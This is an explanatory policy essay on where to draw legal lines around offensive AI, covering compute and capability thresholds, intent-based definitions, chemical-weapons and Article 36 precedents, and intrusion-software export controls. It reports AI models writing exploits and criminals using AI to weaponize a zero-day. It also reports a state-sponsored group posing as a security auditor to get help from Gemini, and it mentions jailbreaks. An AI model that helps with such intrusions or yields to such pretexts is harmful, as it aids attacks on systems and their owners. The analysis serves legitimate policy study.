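# Where to draw the line for offensive AI: capability, authority or intended use

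## Three ways to draw a line around offensive AI

Offensive AI is an AI system, or a use of one, that attacks people, computers or infrastructure, or materially helps someone attack them. Governments, armed forces and AI companies restrict parts of it through export controls, criminal law, contracts and terms of service, and each restriction needs a rule for what it covers. There are three competing kinds of rule. A capability test covers any system that can do a certain thing, regardless of who holds it or why. An authority test depends on whether someone entitled to approve the use has done so. An intended-use test depends on what somebody built the system for or means to do with it.

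Most of the skills involved are dual-use, meaning they serve both harmful and legitimate ends. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that offence comes from how people develop, deploy and control the technology, and is not intrinsic to it. The law still has to define what it covers. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), which deals with the parallel dispute over weapons, warns that a definition's exact scope can unduly limit a legal regime or unfairly expand it. The paper also objects to a proposed definition under which any weapon that qualified would already be illegal to deploy, because that would settle the legal question by definition.

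### One act, three actors

The example here is a single act, finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. Security specialists call the flaw a vulnerability and the code an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability the program's maker does not yet know about. An N-day is one the maker knows about but many users have not yet patched.

AI models can now do this work largely unaided. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested one of its general-purpose models. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guesses, and either reported no bug or wrote a bug report with a demonstration exploit.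 One run, which cost under $50, found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The full search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

A hired security tester might want such a result. The *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes assessors who try to defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. The parties agree on those constraints in a document before the test begins. Under NIST's definition of *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, this document gives the team authority to carry out defined activities without further permission.

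Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminal groups that planned a mass attack using a zero-day flaw in a popular web-based administration tool. Their script could bypass two-factor authentication, but only with a valid password. Google's analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped find and weaponize the flaw, partly because the script contained textbook-style explanatory notes and an invented severity score. They alerted the vendor, and this may have prevented the attack.

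The third actor is a military unit, the US Army's cyber command. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command began building a workforce of AI agents in April 2026, with exploitation analysts among the first roles. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that the agents serve missions to secure the network, defend it or attack it, and that a human stays in the loop on all their work for now. US Cyber Command's budget request for AI in cyber operations rose from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to Matishak's *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (2026).

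Under a capability test, these are the same case. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also make the model better at patching. Working from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier model Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. A line drawn anywhere between those two results would cover the newer model whether a tester or a thief had it.

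An authority test separates the actors by who gave them permission. The tester has the client's signature, the unit has orders from its government, and the thief has no authorisation.

An intended-use test sorts the three differently. The tester wants the hole closed, and the thief wants money. The unit may want to close a hole in its own network or to get into an adversary's, so the test can put work the unit does on the same day, with the same model, into two different classes.

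### Whose capability, whose permission, whose purpose

Each test has several versions, and the choice of version can determine the result. The table assumes a general-purpose model that exceeds whatever capability line applies, and a military unit that is breaking into a foreign network.

| Version of the test | Hired tester | Thief | Military unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the model or the whole system | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
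| Permission of the target's owner | Allowed | Restricted | Restricted |
| Permission of the state | Allowed if the law or a licence permits testing | Restricted | Allowed |
| Permission of the model's provider | Allowed if the provider accepts the customer and the task | Restricted, unless he gets past the checks | Depends on the provider's terms |
| Designer's purpose | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
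| Declared purpose | Allowed | Allowed for as long as the lie holds | Depends on whether the rule accepts military ends |
| User's state of mind | Allowed | Restricted | Depends on whether the rule accepts military ends |

Capability may mean what the model can do alone or what it can do with its harness, the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory, instructions and checks (many engineers call it a scaffold). In Anthropic's search, a simple harness had the model rank files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to hold interesting bugs, set parallel copies to work on different files, and passed each report to a final copy for checking. Attackers build harnesses too. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a suspected China-linked actor using two agentic hacking tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One of the tools had a memory system that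 tracked the target's exposed points. A rule based only on the bare model leaves out any capability that such software adds.

Safeguards complicate the measurement further. They are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving help its provider has ruled out, and a jailbreak is a way around them. Corsi and colleagues define raw capability as what a system can do independent of any safeguards, and they treat access to the system separately. By that definition, a model that refuses every request for an exploit is as capable as an otherwise identical model that complies. A rule that classified models as customers receive them, with safeguards in place, would put the two in different classes.

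A regulator can also measure capability or infer it from the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act does both. Article 51, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, covers a general-purpose model if technical evaluation shows that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission finds it equivalent. The article also presumes that any model trained with more than a set amount of computation has such capabilities.

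Authority can come from at least three sources: the owner of the target computer, a state, and the company that provides the model. These can conflict, as when a state orders an intrusion that no owner would permit, or a provider refuses a tester whom the owner has hired. Providers exercise their authority mainly through trusted access, which limits a restricted capability to users whose identity and role they have checked. Anthropic, for example, first released Mythos Preview to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers.

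The oldest way to draw the line by intended use is to look at what the designer meant the system to do, which suits a product built for one job. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recounts how the EU tried this on AI as a whole. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted systems by the risks of their use, with strict duties for software that screens job applicants but not for spam filters. General-purpose models had no single use to sort by, since one model can support thousands of applications at once. Several groups, including Uuk's own, pointed out the gap in August 2021, and the negotiators closed it in December 2023 with separate duties for such models. As Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) explains, the Act now uses intended use to decide whether a system is high-risk, and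 capability, level of advancement and potential impact to decide whether a general-purpose model carries systemic risk.

A rule can instead depend on the purpose that the deployer or buyer declares. End-use controls in export law are similar, since they apply because of what the buyer will do with an item, not what the item is. But a declared purpose can be false. Google Threat Intelligence Group caught a state-sponsored group telling Google's Gemini model to act as a senior security auditor while it looked for ways into router firmware, and the request would have read much the same from a real auditor.

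The last test is the user's actual state of mind, which is the usual concern of criminal law. It separates the auditor from the impostor in principle, but someone has to prove what the user intended. Partly for that reason, *The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes a definition of AI weaponization that combines intent with capability. Definitions that combine design with use have a different problem. Corsi and colleagues define offensive applications as systems "designed or utilized" for attack, so a general-purpose coding model becomes an offensive application once a thief uses it for an attack, even though it wasn't designed for one.

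### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Capability tests usually take the form of a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a state working group, defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. The quantity can describe the company, such as its headcount, if lawmakers prefer to regulate developers rather than models or uses.

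The debate over frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) focuses mainly on three quantities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is the source of the standard distinction between them.

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used in training. California, New York and Illinois all set theirs at 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), and the EU sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵. Developers can estimate the number before training starts, but it is a weak indicator of danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look.

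A capability threshold is defined by something the model can do, such as writing working exploits without human help, and developers test for it. Koessler and colleagues consider this a better proxy for risk than compute and recommend it as the main trigger for extra safety measures. It is still a proxy, because the harm also depends on how many malicious people can use the model, how able and willing they are to cause harm, and how well society has prepared.

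A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In the paper's example, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Older industries already use risk thresholds. US aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. In theory this is the ideal test for AI too, but the paper judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide cases alone.

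The paper's remedy is to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed that limit without safeguards. The paper found that companies mostly left likelihood out when setting thresholds in 2024. This can make the thresholds too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or defenders may already have caught up.

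Compute and capability thresholds are thus both versions of the capability test, since the first infers capability from compute and the second measures it. A risk threshold also brings in authority and intended use, because estimating risk means considering who can use the model and what they want to do with it. If a developer releases a model to fifty vetted firms and later to the public, its compute and capability stay the same, but the risk changes.

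### Five yardsticks

Four of the five standards for judging such lines come from *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), comments that the Institute for Law & AI published as the authors' own views. Arnold and Bernardo wrote about definitions of AI models, but the same standards fit a rule about permission or purpose.

A line drawn around offensive AI can cover harmless systems, miss harmful ones, or do both. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that some models trained with a great deal of compute may pose minimal concerns, while certain low-compute models could be a significant risk. A line can also become less accurate over time. The Institute for Law & AI calls the gap between a rule's wording and its purpose "governance misspecification" and applies the idea to compute thresholds.

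*Is it hard to evade?* Arnold and Bernardo consider training compute hard to game but see an obstacle in distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to reproduce much of a larger one's performance. Evasion is simpler when companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier AI rule in New York that let them do this, and noncompliance was widespread. Any test that relies on what the regulated party declares can be evaded in the same way.

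People should be able to tell in advance which side of the line they are on. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that when the line is unclear, some companies do more than the law requires out of caution, while others do less and are punished. The public then pays for more enforcement and litigation and gets less protection. With a compute line, most developers can tell where they stand because they are far above or far below it. With a line based on permission, a security tester might have to work out whether the client's permission covers a supplier's server that the client's network depends on.

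*Can it be updated?* The EU's compute line dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments wanted. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, whereas California's law requires only an annual reassessment. The California Department of Technology collects comments on the definitions and sends recommendations to the legislature, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Opponents of updating have fair reasons, since companies want to plan and legislators fear that an agency will stretch the law or lack the expertise to revise it well. Arnold and Bernardo would address these worries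 with reviews at fixed intervals, a properly staffed body to make the updates, and a clause stating the law's purpose.

*Can it be applied before harm is done?* This fifth yardstick adapts what *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls determination time, the point at which someone can first measure the quantity in a rule. Compute is available before training, test results only after development, and real-world impact only after deployment. A duty cannot work if it has to start before its trigger can be measured. For example, a developer who learns after release that a model is over the line can no longer change how it chose the training data. Determination time also applies to permission and purpose. Permission is known before a test begins, because the client signs the rules of engagement first, but Google's analysts inferred the criminals' purpose from an exploit that already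 existed.

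## A definition of AI weaponization by intent and capability

*The LLM Mirage*, a January 2026 paper by Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, defines AI weaponization as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to inflict physical, digital or psychological harm, to give one side an asymmetric advantage in a conflict, or to contribute materially to either. Either intent or capability is enough on its own. Authority is not a criterion, so an army that attacks with AI under lawful orders has weaponized it just as a criminal has, although the army's use may be legal.

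Gupta and Reddie use the intent trigger, which concerns the user, to distinguish a terrorist group from a toxicology researcher. Because intent alone is not enough for prevention, they add the capability trigger, which covers any system that can design new pathogens or generate zero-day exploits, whatever its developer says it is for.

The paper's examples of digital harm are destroying data, disabling critical infrastructure and disrupting networks. They don't include data theft, though spying might qualify as an asymmetric advantage. Psychological harm covers propaganda, deepfakes and disinformation on a scale meant to incite violence, disrupt civic processes or imitate official communications.

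An asymmetric advantage lets a smaller force neutralize a larger one, and the paper applies the idea to intelligence analysis, logistics and electronic warfare. Gupta and Reddie say this element excludes ordinary commercial efficiency, but their wording requires either harm or an asymmetric advantage, not both. Logistics software that let a small army outmanoeuvre a large one could therefore count as weaponized AI even if it hurt nobody.

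A system materially facilitates harm if it reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker needs, for instance by working out how to synthesize a nerve agent or by finding software flaws on its own. The paper limits this to systems whose harmful effect is immediate or achievable with minor modifications. A crop-monitoring model does not qualify, because it would need substantial retraining or a new architecture to identify military targets.

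### The case against compute

Gupta and Reddie want this definition to replace training compute as the measure of danger. They trace the use of compute to research showing that language models improve predictably with scale, and to the practical needs of export officials, who can count chips and license shipments. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, cited the risk of mass-casualty weapons and cyber attacks but set its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations.

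Gupta and Reddie argue that a rule with no stated harm is politically easy to trade away. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework that restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights. Within four months it announced that it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Because nobody had specified the misuse that the controls were meant to stop, officials could relax them without showing that the risk had gone. A definition would not have prevented the reversal, and Gupta and Reddie claim only that it would change what officials have to argue about.

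Their strategic argument is that dangerous systems can be small. Ukraine's armed forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on Nvidia Jetson Orin modules roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. A model trained on Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, picks out radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. All these models fall far below any compute threshold now in law. Cheap models like these matter in war because they can help a drone costing thousands of dollars destroy equipment costing millions.

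These examples show that a compute threshold misses targeting models, but they are weak evidence about cyber attack. Mythos Preview's skill at exploits came from general improvements, so the largest general-purpose models are a sensible place to look first for cyber capabilities. *The LLM Mirage* calls compute an unstable substitute for defining the harm and testing for it, though it does not call compute irrelevant.

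### Live benchmarks

The proposed tests cover three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and military functions such as target recognition. Each benchmark would specify its data, performance measure, operating conditions and hardware.

A chemical test would check whether a model can design a new toxic molecule or a workable route to making one, and would score the predicted toxicity, novelty and feasibility. A cyber test would have the model attack vulnerable programs in a sandbox, with and without access to the source code, and record how long it took to find flaws and how often its exploits worked. A targeting test would measure accuracy on overhead images as the sensors degraded. The existing WMDP benchmark tests for knowledge of hazardous facts, which Gupta and Reddie consider insufficient because a model can answer questions about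 chemical precursors without being able to plan a synthesis.

The benchmarks are "live" because testing is continuous. A chip maker seeking an export licence would lend its hardware to evaluators, and a company with a large proprietary dataset would supply a representative sample. Academics and trusted outside groups would then use both to build the best algorithms they could. The Commerce Department would still use compute thresholds, but would base them on the test results. If automated vulnerability discovery turned out to work on a cluster of mid-tier chips, for example, the department would have to update its thresholds at once. Testing would take place in a sealed-off part of the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power, under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST.

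The plan would make the capability test easier to update. But it doesn't set the score at which a system counts as weaponized, so developers can't tell which side of the line a model is on. It also rewards researchers for building systems that may do well on dangerous tasks, and any that succeed would count as weaponized under the capability trigger. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge other risks: central testing could become a bottleneck, developers could train for the tests, and a narrow idea of state security could draw attention away from harm to civilians.

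### How the chemical treaty uses purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best-developed precedent for a line drawn by purpose. It starts with a broad definition based on capability, under which a toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. According to *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, every such chemical counts as a weapon unless it is developed, produced, stockpiled or used for a purpose the treaty does not prohibit. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty lists only the permitted purposes, so it covers new kinds of misuse without an amendment. For example, police may use tear gas for domestic law enforcement, but the same gas is a chemical weapon when used as a method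 of warfare.

Under what the OPCW calls the principle of consistency, a chemical must have a permitted purpose, and its type and quantity must fit that purpose. The quantity gives inspectors evidence of intent, which they could not otherwise observe.

States and inspectors use three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide where to look. Under the treaty's annex, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces as *Guidelines for Schedules of Chemicals*, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so an unlisted poison made for an attack is still illegal. Which schedule a chemical is on depends on how dangerous it is and how much legitimate industry needs it. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* has examples of civilian uses, and the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* guidance gives the thresholds for Schedule 3.

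| List | Example | Civilian use | Declaration required above | Inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Ricin | Biomedical research | 100 g a year at a research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratory | The same amount |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas | Inks, dyes and resins | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

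The limits are tightest for Schedule 1, which also includes sarin and VX. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It must make them mainly at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres.

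Inspectors check the declared purpose of Schedule 2 chemicals. Under the same site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a plant declares how much it makes or uses and for what purpose. Inspectors arrive with as little as 48 hours' notice, examine the records, take samples to look for undeclared chemicals, and check that nobody has diverted the declared ones. For example, a plant that declares thiodiglycol for making ink should be able to show that it was used for ink.

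### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Gupta and Reddie's legal model is the law of armed conflict, in particular Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would be illegal "in some or all circumstances" (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*).

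Lawand (2006) explains in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* that reviewers must judge a weapon together with its expected method of use. They examine its technical description, its actual performance and its effects on health and the environment. They check these against bans on particular weapons and against general rules, such as those that protect civilians from indiscriminate attack. A review should take place before the weapon enters the arsenal, and it can lead to a ban or to restrictions on use. Gupta and Reddie infer from this that effects and foreseeable use matter more than physical form, so a model that selects targets is a means of warfare whether it runs in a missile or in a data centre.

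Article 36 has two weaknesses as a precedent here. It requires a state to check whether using a weapon would be lawful, but it doesn't define when a general-purpose product becomes a weapon. States also review their own weapons, whereas inspectors from an international body check declarations under the chemical treaty. Sweden and the United States set up formal reviews in 1974, before the protocol existed, but in 2006 Lawand could name only six states that had procedures and had shared the documents with the ICRC.

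Capability alone is not enough under either precedent. The chemical treaty lets a laboratory hold a little VX to test protective equipment, and an Article 36 review covers how an armed force expects to use a weapon. The treaty's definition requires both a harmful capability and the absence of a permitted purpose, whereas Gupta and Reddie require either a harmful capability or a harmful intent.

### The drug-discovery model

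An experiment published in 2022 shows what difference this makes. The Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's program MegaSyn generated candidate drug molecules and scored them, rewarding activity against a disease target and penalizing predicted toxicity. As Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, he, Fabio Urbina and their colleagues changed the scoring to reward toxicity too, and steered the search towards compounds like the nerve agent VX.

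In under six hours, the model produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included VX, other known chemical warfare agents, and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team used open data and a 2015 Mac, which supports the argument that compute is a poor measure of danger.

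Nobody made the molecules in this experiment. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the model, but not whether the compounds were as toxic as predicted. Margaret Kosal, a chemical weapons policy specialist quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, points out that making and safely handling even known agents takes expertise and materials, and that new agents are harder because nobody has studied their properties.

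MegaSyn probably met the definition in *The LLM Mirage* even before anyone changed its scoring, because a small modification was enough to make it design toxic molecules. The paper also lists designing routes to nerve agents as an example of facilitation. A defender could answer that MegaSyn produced molecular structures without instructions for making them, and that the remaining chemistry is most of the work. That argument might exempt MegaSyn, but it would not exempt a model that also planned the synthesis, which is a feature a legitimate drug company would want.

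The model isn't a chemical weapon under the chemical treaty, because it isn't a chemical, a munition or equipment designed for use with one. If somebody made one of the new molecules for an attack, the general purpose criterion would cover that molecule even though it appeared on no list. The treaty therefore applies later than the definition does, once there is a substance to find.

### The crop monitor and the coding model

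The intent trigger works well on the crop-monitoring model. An army that used it unmodified to find and burn an enemy's harvest would be weaponizing it, while a farmer using it would not. The exclusion for difficult retraining is less reliable, because the difficulty depends on who does the retraining. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a 2026 paper on generative chemistry, separates laypeople from small committed groups and from states, which may be able to rebuild the datasets and models themselves. Retraining a crop model to recognize vehicles could be very hard for a layperson but routine for a defence ministry. Retraining can also become easier as tools improve, so the crop model could come to count as weaponized without any change to the model itself.

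A general coding model that can write exploits is a clearer case, because Gupta and Reddie count the generation of zero-day exploits as a weaponized capability regardless of the developer's intent. Mythos Preview therefore qualified as soon as it could do this reliably, and so does every frontier model that has caught up with it. The same problem arises with the terrorist and the toxicologist. Once a model can design the poison, both are using a weaponized system, so the intent trigger no longer distinguishes them. Since either intent or capability is enough to meet the definition, the most capable models meet it by capability alone, and intent matters only for systems below the capability threshold.

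Gupta and Reddie partly answer this objection by writing that their definition can exclude a large model used for benign purposes if there are no credible misuse scenarios. That exclusion covers a model whose dangerous abilities are speculative, but not a coding model of this kind, because criminals have already used AI to find and weaponize a zero-day.

The word "immediate" in the definition arguably excludes a model whose safeguards make it refuse to write exploits. But if a jailbreak takes only an afternoon, it seems to be the kind of easy modification that the definition includes. A benchmark could also require a substantial gain over existing tools, but that would exclude only weaker models.

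The breadth matters less if the label only leads to testing, which makes up much of the paper's plan. But Gupta and Reddie also want the results to justify export controls and release thresholds. If those restrictions followed from capability alone, they would restrict security testers as much as thieves. The same problem arises in biology. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes models that can design antibodies that bind an influenza protein, but that someone could equally use to help a virus bind to human cells.

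### What the chemical treaty can count

One way to fix the definition is to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention and exempt a capable model when its holder has a permitted purpose. The exemption works in the treaty because inspectors can check the purpose, and most of their methods depend on the physical properties of chemicals. A tonne of thiodiglycol is in one place at a time, and a factory uses it up when it makes ink. Inspectors can identify it from a sample and compare the amount that came in with what went out.

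A model's weights are a file that can be copied without changing the original and run without being used up, so an inspector has no stock to check against records. The amount of use doesn't indicate its purpose either. Anthropic's researchers ran their search of OpenBSD a thousand times to get flaws fixed, while a thief may need only one exploit. A test can show what a model can do, as testing a sample can for a chemical, but it can't show what a particular customer intends to do with the model.

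This helps explain why compute has lasted as a regulatory measure despite the objections to it. Chips are physical goods with a traceable supply chain, and officials can count them. But officials can't tell from a count of chips whether a model is repairing software or attacking it. AI's closest equivalent to a factory's records is a provider's log of what customers ask a hosted model to do, but the provider has no log of what happens when someone else runs a copy of the weights.

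## Export controls on intrusion software since 2013

Well before AI models could write exploits, governments were trying to control software that anyone could copy. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 41 states with common export control lists for arms and dual-use goods, added entries on "intrusion software" to its dual-use list. Each member state applies the lists through its own law. According to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*, the aim was to hinder companies such as FinFisher and HackingTeam, which sold spyware to governments.

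### The 2013 definition

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, quote the definition and criticize it. Software has to meet three conditions to count:

- Somebody specially designed it, or modified it, for a particular purpose.
- The purpose is to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures".
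- It extracts data from the device, changes data on it, or changes the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside.

A note exempts debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine. The third condition is a capability test, while the first two depend on the designer's purpose.

The lists control equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop intrusion software. They do not control intrusion software itself. The system an agency uses to plant spyware on a journalist's phone and send it commands is therefore controlled, but the spyware is not. Bratus and colleagues think the drafters chose this structure so that researchers could still exchange samples of malicious code, and they agree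 with that aim.

They argue that it failed because ordinary software uses the same techniques. Engineers patch, monitor and debug programs with Microsoft's Detours library, which intercepts and changes the programs' execution paths. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing the execution path of Windows. Neither example deals with the condition about avoiding detection or defeating countermeasures, which weakens both. Automatic exploit generation is a better example. Researchers were developing software that found flaws and wrote exploits for them, to learn which flaws most needed fixing. A control on software that generates intrusion software covers that work directly.

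Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, answers the point about countermeasures by arguing that defenders have to study exploits that can get past current protections, because those that can't are obsolete. He objects mainly to the phrase "standard execution path". A program's code doesn't show which of its behaviours are standard, because that depends on what its programmers meant it to do, and they sometimes decide only after an attack that a feature was a flaw. The definition therefore depends on the intent of whoever wrote the program under attack, although it was supposed to describe a capability without reference to anyone's intent.

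Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead. They defined this as software that sends out data it did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or from a user or administrator of the computer. The proposal would have replaced the technical line with a test of authority. That test suits spyware, but it would miss a program that wrecks a power station's computers without sending data out.

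### The US proposal and the 2017 repair

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its version of the control in May 2015. According to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada. The proposal explicitly covered penetration-testing products that use intrusion software, and unpublished research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A US security firm would have needed a licence to send such research to its own London office, although BIS said it would treat most such transfers favourably. BIS would have refused licences by default for products with zero-day or rootkit capabilities (a rootkit hides an intruder's presence).

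BIS received almost 300 comments on the proposal, which its *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups into three objections. Many commenters wrote that the entries were too broad and described the intended products inaccurately. Many also objected to the licensing burden on legitimate security work, and others feared that the control on technical knowledge could cripple research. The United States dropped the proposal and went back to the Wassenaar group to renegotiate the text in 2016 and 2017.

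The group published the results in December 2017. It replaced the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", to focus on tools that attackers use. It excluded products limited to basic software updates and exempted technical knowledge that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

Both of these exemptions depend on the recipient and the purpose. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) define vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them, in order to fix it. A researcher in Boston can therefore send a software maker in Berlin unpublished notes on how to build an exploit for the maker's product. The exemption does not cover sending the same notes to an acquaintance who has no part in the repair.

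### Buyers and sellers under the 2021 rule

The US rule of October 2021 kept the definition of intrusion software and added a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The exception lets companies export most controlled tools without applying for a licence, depending on the buyer. It uses existing US country groups, in which Group E covers embargoed countries and Group D covers several kinds of countries of concern.

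| Buyer of a tool that generates, delivers or commands intrusion software | Does the seller need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a Group E country | Yes |
| Government body in a Group D country | Yes, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| Bank, insurer, medical institution or subsidiary of a US company, outside Group E | No |
| Other private buyer in the D:1 or D:5 subgroups | Yes, unless the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
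| Other buyers | No |

Every "no" in the table is conditional. The exception is unavailable if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without authorization from its owner, operator or administrator. This brings the target owner's permission into export law. A police force that means to break into a suspect's phone won't have that permission. On this wording, a seller who knows the plan therefore needs a licence even if the police are in an allied country, and an official decides whether the intrusion is acceptable.

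Far fewer exports need a licence under these conditions than under the 2015 proposal. BIS counted 980 shipments worth $39 million in 2020 under existing categories that the rule affected. Of these, 120, worth about $1.9 million, went to the D:1 or D:5 country groups and would have needed a licence application. BIS had no such data for the new categories.

The technical definition still determines which products the rule covers. According to BIS, a penetration-testing tool meets the description if its maker specially designed or modified it to launch exploits or other malware that count as intrusion software. Port scanners and packet sniffers do not meet it, nor do vulnerability scanners that find flaws without exploiting them. The entries also exclude testing tools that were not designed to avoid detection.

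The controls also exclude some things that look more dangerous. The entries don't cover exploits, so a company does not have to show the government its zero-days to get a licence, though military exploits may fall under separate arms export rules. The export regulations don't cover services or published software. BIS states that running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States for a client abroad is not an export.

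### Article 5 and the repressive buyer

The EU also adopted the Wassenaar entries, but its main addition is Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821, a catch-all that controls unlisted items by end use. It covers cyber-surveillance items that are or may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or international humanitarian law. A national authority can tell an exporter that a sale needs a licence. An exporter who becomes aware of such an intended use must notify the authority, which then decides whether the sale needs one.

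A catch-all control can cover products that a control list misses. Access Now, a digital rights group, saw no indication that the 2013 Wassenaar wording would apply to deep packet inspection equipment. This equipment examines the contents of network traffic, and governments that violate human rights have acquired it. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and security, suggested in 2024 that the catch-all in Article 5 might cover it.

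Even so, the regulation's catch-all applies only to products "specially designed" to watch people covertly by taking or analysing data from computer and telecommunication systems. Under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the product's development, though the product may have other uses. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association, had complained that a draft of the guidelines covered anything "at least suitable" for covert surveillance. The final version still mentions suitability alongside main purpose.

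Article 5 also requires stronger evidence about the buyer than the US exception does. "Aware" means positive knowledge of the intended misuse, so the possibility of misuse is not enough. But exporters cannot choose to remain ignorant. Under the guidelines, they should investigate and look for warning signs, such as marketing that mentions covert surveillance or a buyer with obvious ties to a repressive government.

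By October 2024, authorities and exporters had made little use of Article 5. SIPRI thought one likely reason was that exporters did not know how to apply it. Companies had asked for worked examples, but the guidelines gave none. Examples would help with products such as vulnerability scanners. SIPRI says Article 5 might cover these because attackers also use them, but the guidelines exclude products used purely for network security.

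### The Pall Mall Process and the spyware market

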